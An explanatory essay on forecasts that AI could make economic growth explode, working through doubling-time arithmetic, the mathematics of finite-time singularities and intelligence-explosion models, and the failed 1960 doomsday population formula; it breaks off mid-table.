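# Will AI make economic growth explode? Hockey-stick curves, singularities and how to judge a trajectory without precedent

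## The curves in question and who expects which

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. In the United States it has run at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). Electricity, industrial chemistry and the computer all spread in that period, but they are barely visible in a chart of the growth rate. Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers and some economists expect AI to raise growth to 10, 30 or even 100 percent a year. Others expect it to add a percentage point or two, or a fraction of a point. They also disagree about whether the growth rate will then settle, fall back or keep climbing.

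Output is usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted market value of what a country produces in a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the same measure for the whole world. The 2 percent figure for the United States is growth per person, so total GDP grows faster when the population is also rising.

Economists trace output to labour (people's work), capital (machinery, tools, buildings) and ideas. Ideas are unusual because using them does not deplete them. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between an economist and an AI researcher, Clancy and Besiroglu contrast a building, which gets more crowded with every firm that moves in, with the Python language, which any number of programmers can use at once. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital from output growth. If output grows by 3 percent and additional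 labour and capital account for 2 points, the remaining point is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), a rough proxy for better ideas and better organisation.

### Doubling times, and a bend that is not there

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential and has a constant doubling time. Dividing 70 by the rate gives a good approximation of that time, which is 35 years at 2 percent and 10 years at 7 percent. For high rates it is better to use the exact formula, ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate as a decimal. It gives 2.6 years at 30 percent.

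On an ordinary chart, steady exponential growth looks as if it suddenly speeds up. An economy that starts at 1 and grows by exactly 2 percent every year reaches about 380 after 300 years. After 150 years it has reached only about 20, so the first half of the line lies nearly flat along the bottom. Half of the total increase comes in the last 35 years. Most viewers would probably date a takeoff to somewhere around year 200. But if the chart stops at year 200, the apparent takeoff moves back to about year 100, even though the economy is the same, because the vertical axis now ends at about 52.

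A logarithmic scale removes this illusion. On it, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope depends only on the growth rate, so the line steepens only if the rate rises. A hockey-stick curve (a long, nearly flat stretch, then a steep rise) on an ordinary scale is therefore no evidence that the growth rate has risen, because the same data could form either a straight line or a bend on a logarithmic scale.

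Even continued exponential growth would require a very different economy. World output has grown by about 3.5 percent a year on average, and another century at that pace would make the world economy about 30 times bigger. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* takes this point from the historian Ian Morris, who doubts that the world has enough of the resources it now uses to scale up today's economy by that much.

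### Four futures

The simplest future is steady growth at 2 percent, a straight line on the logarithmic chart. This still allows for AI to speed up growth for a decade or two while firms adopt it. Growth could then return to 2 percent, which would leave the line parallel to its old path but higher up. Economists call that a level effect. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, describes it as the historical pattern for broadly useful technologies such as electricity and computers, which made people permanently richer without permanently speeding up growth.

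AI might instead raise growth from 2 percent to, say, 6 or 15 percent, where it would stay. On the logarithmic chart, this is a straight line that bends into a steeper one. After the bend, growth is exponential again.

Under super-exponential growth, the growth rate keeps rising, so the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic chart. Shenk illustrates this with growth of 2 percent in the first year, 8 percent in the fifth and 25 percent in the tenth. He calls this an "economic singularity", but his example doesn't establish one, because a growth rate can keep rising without output ever becoming infinite. If the rate rose by one percentage point every year, the economy would be more than doubling annually after a century, but output would still be finite at every date.

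Singular growth is the special case in which the model reaches infinity at a finite date. This happens, for example, if each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 10 years, the next take 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20 years. In the model, output doubles infinitely many times before year 20 and has no defined value at year 20. Whether a feedback loop behaves like this depends on how strongly output feeds back into its own growth.

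Hardly anyone thinks that a real economy would reach infinite output. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population since the birth of Jesus and projected an infinite number of people in 2026. The foundation Open Philanthropy retells the story in its study of long-run growth. It takes the forecast as tongue in cheek, but notes that any super-exponential model of the kind that fits history well also has the strange implication of reaching infinity by a finite date. A singularity in an equation is best read as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over by that date at the latest. The model gives no information about what that is.

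In AI circles, "singularity" often has a looser meaning. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting that the singularity had begun. He meant scientific and technical progress too fast for people to keep up with, and quoted the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 description of the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new ..." Someone can believe this without having a view on whether output will become infinite.

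"Explosive growth" describes how fast an economy grows, whatever the shape of the curve. The usual threshold is about 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the normal pace. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines it as a year in which gross world product exceeds 130 percent of its previous peak, so merely recovering from a crash doesn't count. Clancy and Besiroglu instead debate growth at ten times the past century's rate, or about 20 percent a year, for at least a decade. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* cites a definition of "transformative" AI as AI that brings growth of 20 to 30 percent a year. A steady 30 percent would count as explosive even without further acceleration, and a growth rate could rise slowly for decades without getting near the threshold.

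### From rates to levels

People are bad at judging how much a growth rate implies. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first deciding how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate needed to get there. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes only 4.7 percent growth a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make the country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

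| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,600 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 33,000 times | 1 billion times |

Growth would not jump to its new rate overnight, and Moll and Imas point out that a slow start requires faster growth later to reach the same income. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, income must grow 6.1 percent a year for the next ten to double by year 15. Clancy notes that ten years at 20 percent produce about as much growth as 90 years at 2 percent, and that 90 years was long enough to get from covered wagons to rocket ships.

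Moll and Imas suspect that most people would name much lower growth rates if someone asked them about levels first. That seems likely, but it is a hunch about psychology, and intuitions about levels can also mislead. An American in the 1870s would surely have found it hard to believe that their descendants would be nearly twenty times as rich, which is the result of 150 years of 2 percent growth. Asking about levels clarifies what a forecast implies but cannot show that the forecast is wrong.

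### Who expects what

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to roughly 10 to 15 percent a year, in a February 2026 *New York Times* piece cited by Moll and Imas. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year "may be possible." He expects AI to speed up scientific research, medicine, manufacturing, supply chains and finance all at once. The word "sustained" suggests he means a shift to a faster steady rate rather than a singularity.

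*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) goes higher, saying that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond." The words "and beyond" allow for a rate that is still rising. Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who went on to found an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024).

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people on social media to start "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s." Elon Musk endorsed the post. Moll and Imas take it to mean a doubling every year, which is growth of 100 percent, but the quoted words also allow slower growth. Two doublings over the decade would take 15 percent a year, and three would take 23 percent. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic研究员：2030年代，普通人或比今天的富豪过得更好*, a Chinese financial news item, Douglas reasons that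 if investment in computing power keeps growing fast, AI could add productive capacity equal to another world GDP by the early 2030s. This also fits the slower reading, since it would mean one doubling in five or six years, or 12 to 15 percent a year, and then only if all the new capacity turns into output that somebody buys.

Other dramatic claims also look smaller when converted to annual growth rates. On 9 September 2026 Musk posted that AI and robots would more than double the global economy in less than ten years (Phillips 2026, *Musk Said AI Would Double the World Economy*). That requires a minimum of just over 7 percent growth a year, about twice the world's usual pace and far below the explosive threshold. The headline figure from Clark's IMF appearance was an American economy growing from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, which he admitted sounds outlandish (The News International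 2026, *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030*). If those are constant dollars and the growth starts in 2026, that is 10 percent a year.

The headline called this a forecast, which is probably too strong. Anthropic's economic model has a "modest," a "substantial" and an "extreme" scenario, and Moll and Imas note that only the extreme one reaches double digits. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the company does not say which it considers most likely. Clark expects AI to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume. So $44 trillion looks more like the top of the range than the middle.

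Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a much more reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely. They decline to call this a forecast, although they have put money on a related bet. They describe themselves as "extremely bullish" on AI, think that an explosion in its capabilities is already under way, and accept that standard growth theory permits double-digit growth. But they doubt that all the other conditions for such growth will be met: fast automation across the whole economy, customers who keep spending on what machines make, firms that invest in making it, no ruinous cyberattacks, and automated research that speeds up technology itself.

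Many economists expect still less growth. Shenk reports that Goldman Sachs projects an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year over a decade, on the view that investors will fund whatever earns a return. Models from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, barely reach half a point, because regulation, licensing and liability slow adoption. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects even less, estimating a total gain of 0.71 percent over ten years. Shenk compares this with scenarios by another economist, Anton Korinek, that reach 18 percent annual growth, and calls the difference 25-fold. But that compares a ten-year total with a yearly rate. On a yearly basis, the ratio is roughly 250. Since Korinek is an academic economist, the disagreement is not simply between economists and technologists.

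The main reason to expect very fast growth is that AI could replace human workers, including researchers, and an economy can build computers far faster than it can raise and train people. The main reason for doubt is that production and research consist of many interdependent tasks, so the ones AI cannot yet do limit the value of those it can. Jones accepts both arguments, thinking it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth but expecting these weak links to delay the large gains.

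Amodei, Clark and Douglas work for a company that sells AI, and Aschenbrenner invests in AI. That is a reason to check their arithmetic, but it has no bearing on whether their reasoning is sound. Moll and Imas put more weight on the less cynical explanation that people inside the industry see extraordinary change every day and extrapolate it to the rest of the economy.

The disagreement is also partly about dates. Moll and Imas confine themselves to the next 10 to 15 years, while Clancy and Besiroglu discuss what would follow once AI can do most or all of the work that people do. In 2023, Besiroglu thought this was about 80 percent likely to happen this century. A person could agree with Moll and Imas about 2035 and with Besiroglu about 2060. There are no data on that later world, only growth models, and Clancy doubts that they are reliable there, since a simplification that is harmless at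 2 percent growth might matter a great deal at 20 percent. *Explosive growth from AI automation* takes the argument for an explosion seriously but also concludes that high confidence seems unwarranted, because the prediction applies models outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

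## When growth reaches infinity in finite time, and when it does not

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could do the same, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The idea depends on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Growth from such a loop can die out, settle into an exponential path, keep accelerating forever, or reach infinity at a finite date.

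Let A stand for the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI software. The usual equation for the loop is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k is a positive constant, and the growth exponent p measures how strongly the current level of A affects that speed. Doubling A doubles the speed if p is 1 and quadruples it if p is 2.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows how recent models of automated AI research lead to this equation. The amount of AI labour is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so better software also enlarges the research workforce. With hardware fixed, p equals 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how progress responds to research effort and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. So p is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. But A here is software efficiency, not GDP, and software could improve enormously while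 the economy still lacked the power stations and factories to make full use of it.

Dividing both sides by A^p and integrating gives, for any p other than 1,

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt

where A₀ is the level at time zero. If p is below 1, the right-hand side rises in a straight line for ever, and A grows as a power of time: as t squared for p = 0.5, and roughly as t to the power 1,000 for p = 0.999. Any exponential eventually overtakes such a curve. If p is exactly 1, the solution is the exponential A₀e^(kt).

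If p is above 1, 1 − p is negative, and the right-hand side falls in a straight line until it reaches zero. The left-hand side is A raised to a negative power, which is zero only when A is infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity at time 1/((p − 1)g), where g is the growth rate at the start. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, or half as long when p = 2.

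### A worked case

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works through the case p = 1.39, which follows from one set of published estimates of λ and β. A starts growing at ln 2 / 4.5 = 0.154 per month, a rate that would double it every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. With p = 1.39, A reaches infinity after 1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months.

Most of the growth comes at the end. A reaches ten times its starting level after about 10 months and a thousand times after 15.5 months. It passes a million times that level only about two days before the singularity.

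Because growth accelerates from the start, the first doubling takes 3.94 months, not 4.5. If 4.5 months is instead the length of the first doubling, the singularity moves to 19 months. So anyone who turns a reported doubling time into a date needs to know whether it was calculated from the initial growth rate or is the time the first doubling takes.

The date is even more sensitive to p. With the same initial growth rate, p = 1.1 gives a singularity after 5.4 years and p = 1.01 after 54 years. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) makes the same point by writing the exponent as (n + 1)/n, which puts the singularity at time n. As the exponent falls towards 1, the singularity comes later, but it still occurs in finite time as long as the exponent is above 1. Growth before the singularity can be similar for exponents just above and just below 1. After three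 years, A has grown about 300-fold with p = 1.01 and 220-fold with p = 0.99, although only p = 1.01 leads to infinity in finite time.

The smooth equation also leaves out chance, so Li and colleagues replaced it with separate ideas that arrive at random, more often as A rises, each multiplying A by a fixed factor. The threshold stays at p = 1, but the singularity now has a range of possible dates. If each idea improves A by 1 percent, the singularity arrives after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90 percent of cases. If each idea doubles A, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months, and if each multiplies it by ten, the range is 6.9 to 57 months. Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

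### The general blow-up condition

Nothing obliges a real feedback loop to follow a power law. In the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), the speed of improvement can depend on A in any way. Climbing a small step dA then takes the time dA/f(A), and adding up all the steps from A₀ to infinity gives the total time:

∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A reaches infinity in finite time only if this integral converges, and the integral's value is the time it takes. The speed f(A) must also stay positive as A rises, because otherwise A stalls.

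*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses the same test to set a latest possible date. If the speed of improvement never drops below aA^p, for some constant a and some p above 1, A reaches infinity no later than time A₀^(1−p)/(a(p − 1)). An irregular process can therefore still reach infinity in finite time, as long as its speed stays above such a power law throughout. That condition is demanding because it must hold at levels of A that nobody has reached.

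When dA/dt follows a power law in A, super-exponential growth always reaches infinity in finite time. With other functions it may not, and the standard example is dA/dt = A log A. The growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But substituting u = log A gives du/dt = u, so log A grows exponentially. A is therefore the exponential of an exponential, which is finite at every date.

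The doubling times explain why. Under A log A, going from 2^n to 2^(n+1) takes about 1/n units of time. The doublings get shorter, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. Under A(log A)², the doubling times shrink roughly as 1/n², which has a finite sum, so A does reach infinity in finite time. Under a power law with p above 1, they shrink even faster, by a constant factor each time.

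| Speed of improvement f(A) | Growth of A over time | Infinite at a finite date? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | Straight line | No |
| √A | Square of time | No |
| A | Exponential | No |
| A log A | Exponential of an exponential | No |
| A log A log(log A) | Triple exponential | No |
| A(log A)² | Exponential of a hyperbola | Yes |
| A² | Hyperbola | Yes |
| e^A | Slower than any hyperbola until the last moment | Yes |

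The futurist Ray Kurzweil thought A log A was more than a curiosity. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2009) quotes an exchange with Moravec and Vernor Vinge in which Kurzweil found it hard to justify a power above 1 on theoretical grounds, but suggested that a network of n people might be worth about log n to each of them, and so n log n in total. In a similar example from Ord, A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another.

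One weakness in Kurzweil's case is that an earlier model of his produced doubly exponential growth by assuming that computing resources rise on a fixed exponential schedule. Sandberg objects that knowledge should also increase those resources, and that any such feedback would bring back the singularity. Ord concedes that ideas getting harder to find could easily push growth below the A log A zone. That zone would matter little if smooth equations fully described growth.

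The choice of scale matters less for singularities than for growth rates. If A grows exponentially, log A grows in a straight line, so the same progress can look exponential on one measure and linear on another. But if A becomes infinite at some date, so does log A. (Some other measures can reach infinity harmlessly, as the average time between failures does once a system stops failing.)

### Computers that design faster computers

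The best-known example of a singularity uses a series of shrinking doubling times. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems take over designing the next computers. After the first two years the AI designers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The doublings after that take half a year, a quarter of a year, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

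Ord credits this example to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also traces the argument to Solomonoff, but quotes the sequence of two years, one year, six months from a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Chalmers adds that if each machine were also 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would also pass every finite level within the four years.

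Solomonoff's own model is a little different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts at a time when machines of near-human ability exist but the computer science community is still entirely human. The combined community of people and machines, c, is 1 at that point and grows with spending on AI multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. That computing power doubles every four years at first, and faster in proportion as the community grows. Combining the two rules gives

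dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

where a is 0.173 and R is yearly spending. R = 1 means enough money to buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community every year. The c² makes this a close relative of the case p = 2, and c becomes infinite for any positive R. Solomonoff puts the wait at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01 (an exact solution is about a tenth of a year shorter in each case). A hundredfold cut in spending delays the singularity less than fivefold.

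Solomonoff did not expect growth to become infinite. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Costs had fallen only because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and the expectation that more would be discovered was only "a faith based on performance of the past." He still thought it very likely that the community would grow a hundredfold in 11 years.

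In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest feedback that would still produce a singularity. He began by assuming that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. Computer speed then grows exponentially if people produce knowledge at a steady pace, but reaches a singularity if computers produce it at a rate proportional to their speed.

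Moravec then decided that this was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. With this change, growth is exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge. But if the number of computers also rises with knowledge, total computing power rises as knowledge squared, and growth again reaches infinity in finite time. Sandberg notes that these results amount to the same power-law threshold.

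All these models assume that the whole cycle of invention speeds up along with the computers. A simulated engineer who thinks twice as fast may finish a chip design in half the time, but the factory still takes as long as before to make the chip.

### A floor under the generation time

The loop's generation time, in Ord's terms, is how long one pass around it takes. Suppose that in the four-year example this time cannot fall below a month. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, 46.5 months in total. The sixth would have taken three weeks, but now takes a month, as does every later one.

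After four years, when the original model reaches infinity, the computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. After five years they are about 260,000 times as fast. Their speed then keeps doubling every month, which is very fast but still exponential. A floor of one day or one second would also remove the singularity, although the speed would climb much higher before the growth rate became steady.

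Larger improvements per pass don't bring the singularity back. Under the smooth equation dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1, A reaches infinity after one year. If the same feedback works in yearly steps instead, with A² added to A each year, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over the first five years. This is faster than exponential growth, but A remains finite after any number of years because it results from finitely many additions of finite numbers.

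In this example the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at one year, so a doubling time that approaches zero is a sign of super-exponential growth but not of a singularity. The smooth equation does reach a singularity because it compounds continuously, which in effect makes its generation time zero.

### Ord's theorem

Generation times need not have a floor in principle, so Ord asks how fast they would have to shrink. Call the duration of pass number n Tₙ and the improvement it brings ΔAₙ. For an A that grows in such steps, Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

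- The sum of all the generation times Tₙ is finite. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time.
- The sum of all the improvements ΔAₙ is infinite, so that A has no upper bound.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many passes can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite sum, A stays below a ceiling however many passes there are. But if the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements add up to infinity, infinitely many passes finish by a finite date, and A grows without limit as that date approaches.

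Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, and Ord tests this with two extreme cases. In one, pass n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth pass, a little over two years in, it has 620 digits. But the total time in years, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, has no finite sum, so there is never a singularity.

In the other case, pass n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. All the passes together take about 100.6 years, but the improvements still add up to infinity, so A becomes infinite at the end of that time. This happens even though the passes achieve far less than in the first case, because they shorten slightly faster.

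The theorem distinguishes processes that reach infinity in finite time from those that don't, but it is little help in working out how large A gets by any date that matters. In these cases, the singular process has added only 516 to A after 100 years, about seven months before it reaches infinity. The process without a singularity exceeded that level on its third pass, before the end of its second year. Anyone living through one of them would have much more to fear from the process without a singularity.

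In the smooth power-law equation, super-exponential growth always reaches infinity in finite time. When each improvement pass takes time, growth can accelerate as long as the improvements keep getting larger, but it reaches a singularity only if the passes also become arbitrarily short quickly enough. Ord therefore regards super-exponential growth without a singularity as the normal case.

### A fixed delay

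Li and colleagues get a similar result without dividing progress into steps. In their model, new AI takes a fixed time to deploy, so today's research workforce depends on the AI of, say, three months ago. The AI that the workforce will use over the next three months therefore already exists and is finite, so A can rise by only a finite amount in that time. The same reasoning applies to each later three-month period, so any fixed delay, however short, prevents the singularity.

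Growth is still extreme. With the values that made growth reach infinity after 16.65 months, a three-month delay eventually makes log A double about every 6.4 months. A system 100 times as good as the original would then be 10,000 times as good 6.4 months later, and 100 million times as good 6.4 months after that.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) finds that delay also limits how much spending can speed up AI progress. His model has a reproduction number, like that of an infectious disease, which compares how much improvements in AI help further research with how fast that research gets harder. Above 1, a small extra gain in capability grows from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 it fades. A laboratory can speed up progress by adding researchers or computing power, but no matter how much it adds, the extra gain can multiply by at most the reproduction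 number each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and six-month cycles, the limit is a factor of 2.25 a year. Only shorter cycles or stronger feedback can raise it.

Both results require all the feedback to pass through the delay, and Li and colleagues say theirs would not cover a system that also had an instantaneous channel. Real AI development has many feedback loops of different lengths. In Ord's examples, a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, better training methods take months, and changes to the software around a model take seconds.

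He expects the fast loops to run out of improvements soon if the slow ones stand still. For example, an AI agent that keeps rewriting its surrounding software still runs on the same model. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement, not a measurement. If fast loops could produce most of the progress, the floor might be hours instead of months, and growth could look singular for much longer.

### Ceilings

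A singular equation can be useful even though something has to stop the process it describes before infinity. Sandberg describes economists who rejected such equations by requiring that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never start from zero at a finite date in the past. Among power laws, only p = 1 meets both requirements, since a higher p violates the first and a lower p violates the second. Sandberg objects that no simplified model has to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities and is still useful away from them. A hyperbola might describe AI progress well for only a few years and still cover a huge range of capability.

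The most familiar limit is a ceiling on the level of A. Subtracting a term that starts small and grows faster than the feedback turns an exponential into an S-curve, as in dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, which levels off at K. Super-exponential growth can level off in the same way. Ord lists several possible ceilings for AI:

- what even a perfect reasoner could not predict or achieve
- the matter and energy within reach
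- the best possible silicon chip
- the best possible neural network
- gaps in the training data
- flaws in the AI that starts the process

The last few could stop an explosion far below any physical limit. Sandberg describes one such limit. Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only as the cube of time, so anything that needs matter or energy cannot grow faster than that forever.

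Self-amplification can also end well before A reaches its ceiling. In Burtsev's reference case, research gets harder in inverse proportion to the distance left to the ceiling. If the reproduction number starts at 2.5 and the feedback stays equally strong, the number falls to 1 when A is 60 percent of the way to the ceiling. Progress continues after that, but extra gains no longer build on themselves. A scientific breakthrough could raise the ceiling and restart self-amplification.

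Other ceilings limit how fast A can grow. If A can rise by at most a fixed number of units a year, its path approaches a straight line. If its percentage growth rate has a maximum, the path approaches an exponential. Jafari and colleagues derive limits of this kind from a facility's power supply, cooling, memory and data connections, and from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Such limits rule out infinity as long as the facilities cannot expand without bound, but they may allow a very long climb before they take effect.

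A floor under the generation time works like a speed limit if each pass improves A by a fixed percentage. Ord thinks this combination quite plausible and divides the resulting explosion into phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and A grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the research, passes get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Only this phase is super-exponential.
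3. Passes reach their minimum length, and A grows exponentially again, but at machine speed.
4. A approaches its ceiling, growth slows and the curve flattens.

An equation that reaches infinity in finite time might fit the acceleration phase well, then fail once the passes stop getting shorter, long before A nears its ceiling. The phases resemble a shift from one steady growth rate to a faster one, with an S-curve at the end. How steep the middle phase becomes depends on the minimum generation time, which we can't derive from the theory alone.

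Ord warns against being reassured by the absence of a singularity. If AI only followed the path human researchers would have taken, ten times as fast, the curve would keep its shape. But each year would bring a decade of progress, and safety research, company decisions and society's response might not speed up to match. Solomonoff had a similar worry about a research community a hundred times as large. He listed relativity, automobiles, aeroplanes, fission power, fusion bombs and large digital computers among the developments of the previous hundred years, and asked his readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year.

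## What the long record of population and output suggests

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, three members of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department, applied the equation dA/dt = kA^p to world population long before anyone applied it to software. In *Doomsday* (1960), they fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of population at dates between the time of Christ and 1958. The curve reached infinity late in 2026, and they gave the date as Friday 13 November.

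Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that this may be false of creatures that can communicate. People form coalitions, and a larger coalition may do better against nature. So they let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N, and used the data to find out how steeply. It rose almost exactly in proportion to N, which puts the growth exponent p at about 2. The fitted formula is

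N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the date in years. Because the power is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity. In 1960 that meant 33 years for the next doubling, and by 2016 it meant five or six.

The formula's typical error was about 7 percent, and the date was uncertain by 5.5 years either way. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards, which put the first human about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

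### How the formula failed

The day has now passed. For July 2026 the formula gives 480 billion people, while Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) puts the real number at 8.3 billion. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, dates the failure to the 1990s. In 1994, halfway to the singularity, population was still ahead of schedule, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

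The population growth rate had stopped rising much earlier. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) notes that it peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968. The formula implied growth of only 1.6 percent a year in the 1960s, so population moved above the formula's projection and stayed above it until the 1990s. Anyone who checked only the number of people would have thought the formula sound for about 25 years after the feedback behind it had stopped working.

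The cause was a fall in birth rates. Women had about 5.3 children each in 1963, 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2026, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World*. The demographic transition, the shift from many births and early deaths to few births and long lives, has accompanied rising incomes almost everywhere. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80 percent chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion.

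Von Foerster and colleagues probably never believed in their doomsday date. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, points to their closing discussion, which calls for a "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady. They wanted families to average just over two children. The world is now roughly at that level, and mostly got there without the heavy taxes on larger families that they listed as one option. They had discussed famine and crowding as possible ends to accelerating population growth, but it ended because parents with more money chose to have fewer children.

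### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change*, a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, proposes a mechanism for the hyperbola. In its model, people, land and technology produce output. Land is fixed, so at any given level of technology an additional person lowers the average income. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows when income is above a subsistence level and shrinks when it is below. Better technology therefore increases the population rather than average income. If land earns a third of output, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people.

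More people also improve technology. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology's growth rate is proportional to population. Putting the two halves together gives

(dN/dt)/N = gN/(1 − α)

where g is research productivity per person and 1 − α is land's share of output. Multiplying both sides by N shows that dN/dt is proportional to N², so p is 2, the value that von Foerster and colleagues had found by fitting.

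This loop can continue even if ideas get harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, population's growth rate is proportional to roughly N^(2/3), and p drops to 5/3. That is still above 1, so the model still reaches infinity in finite time. Kremer avoids this by letting population respond to income with a delay. Income then rises slowly, and once people are rich enough, further increases in income reduce births.

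Kremer compared population with its growth rate over 37 periods starting in 1 million BC. Annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Population growth averaged less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, and 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600.

His other, more original test compares regions that rising seas cut off from one another when the ice age ended: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas came second with 0.36, then Australia with 0.026. Tasmania lacked several Australian tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the odds of the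 four regions still inhabited falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24.

This is suggestive, but it is one ranking of four places that also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. The density figures fit the ranking less well, since estimates for Tasmania range from 0.018 to 0.074, and its density may have been higher than Australia's.

### A sequence of steady growth rates

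Hanson (1998; figures here are from the May 2000 revision), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted the same history with a series of exponentials instead of a hyperbola. In his account, the world economy has grown at a roughly constant rate for very long periods, and occasionally a new, much faster mode of growth has taken over. He used estimates of world output going back two million years and estimated from the data how abruptly each mode replaced the last.

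| Mode | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
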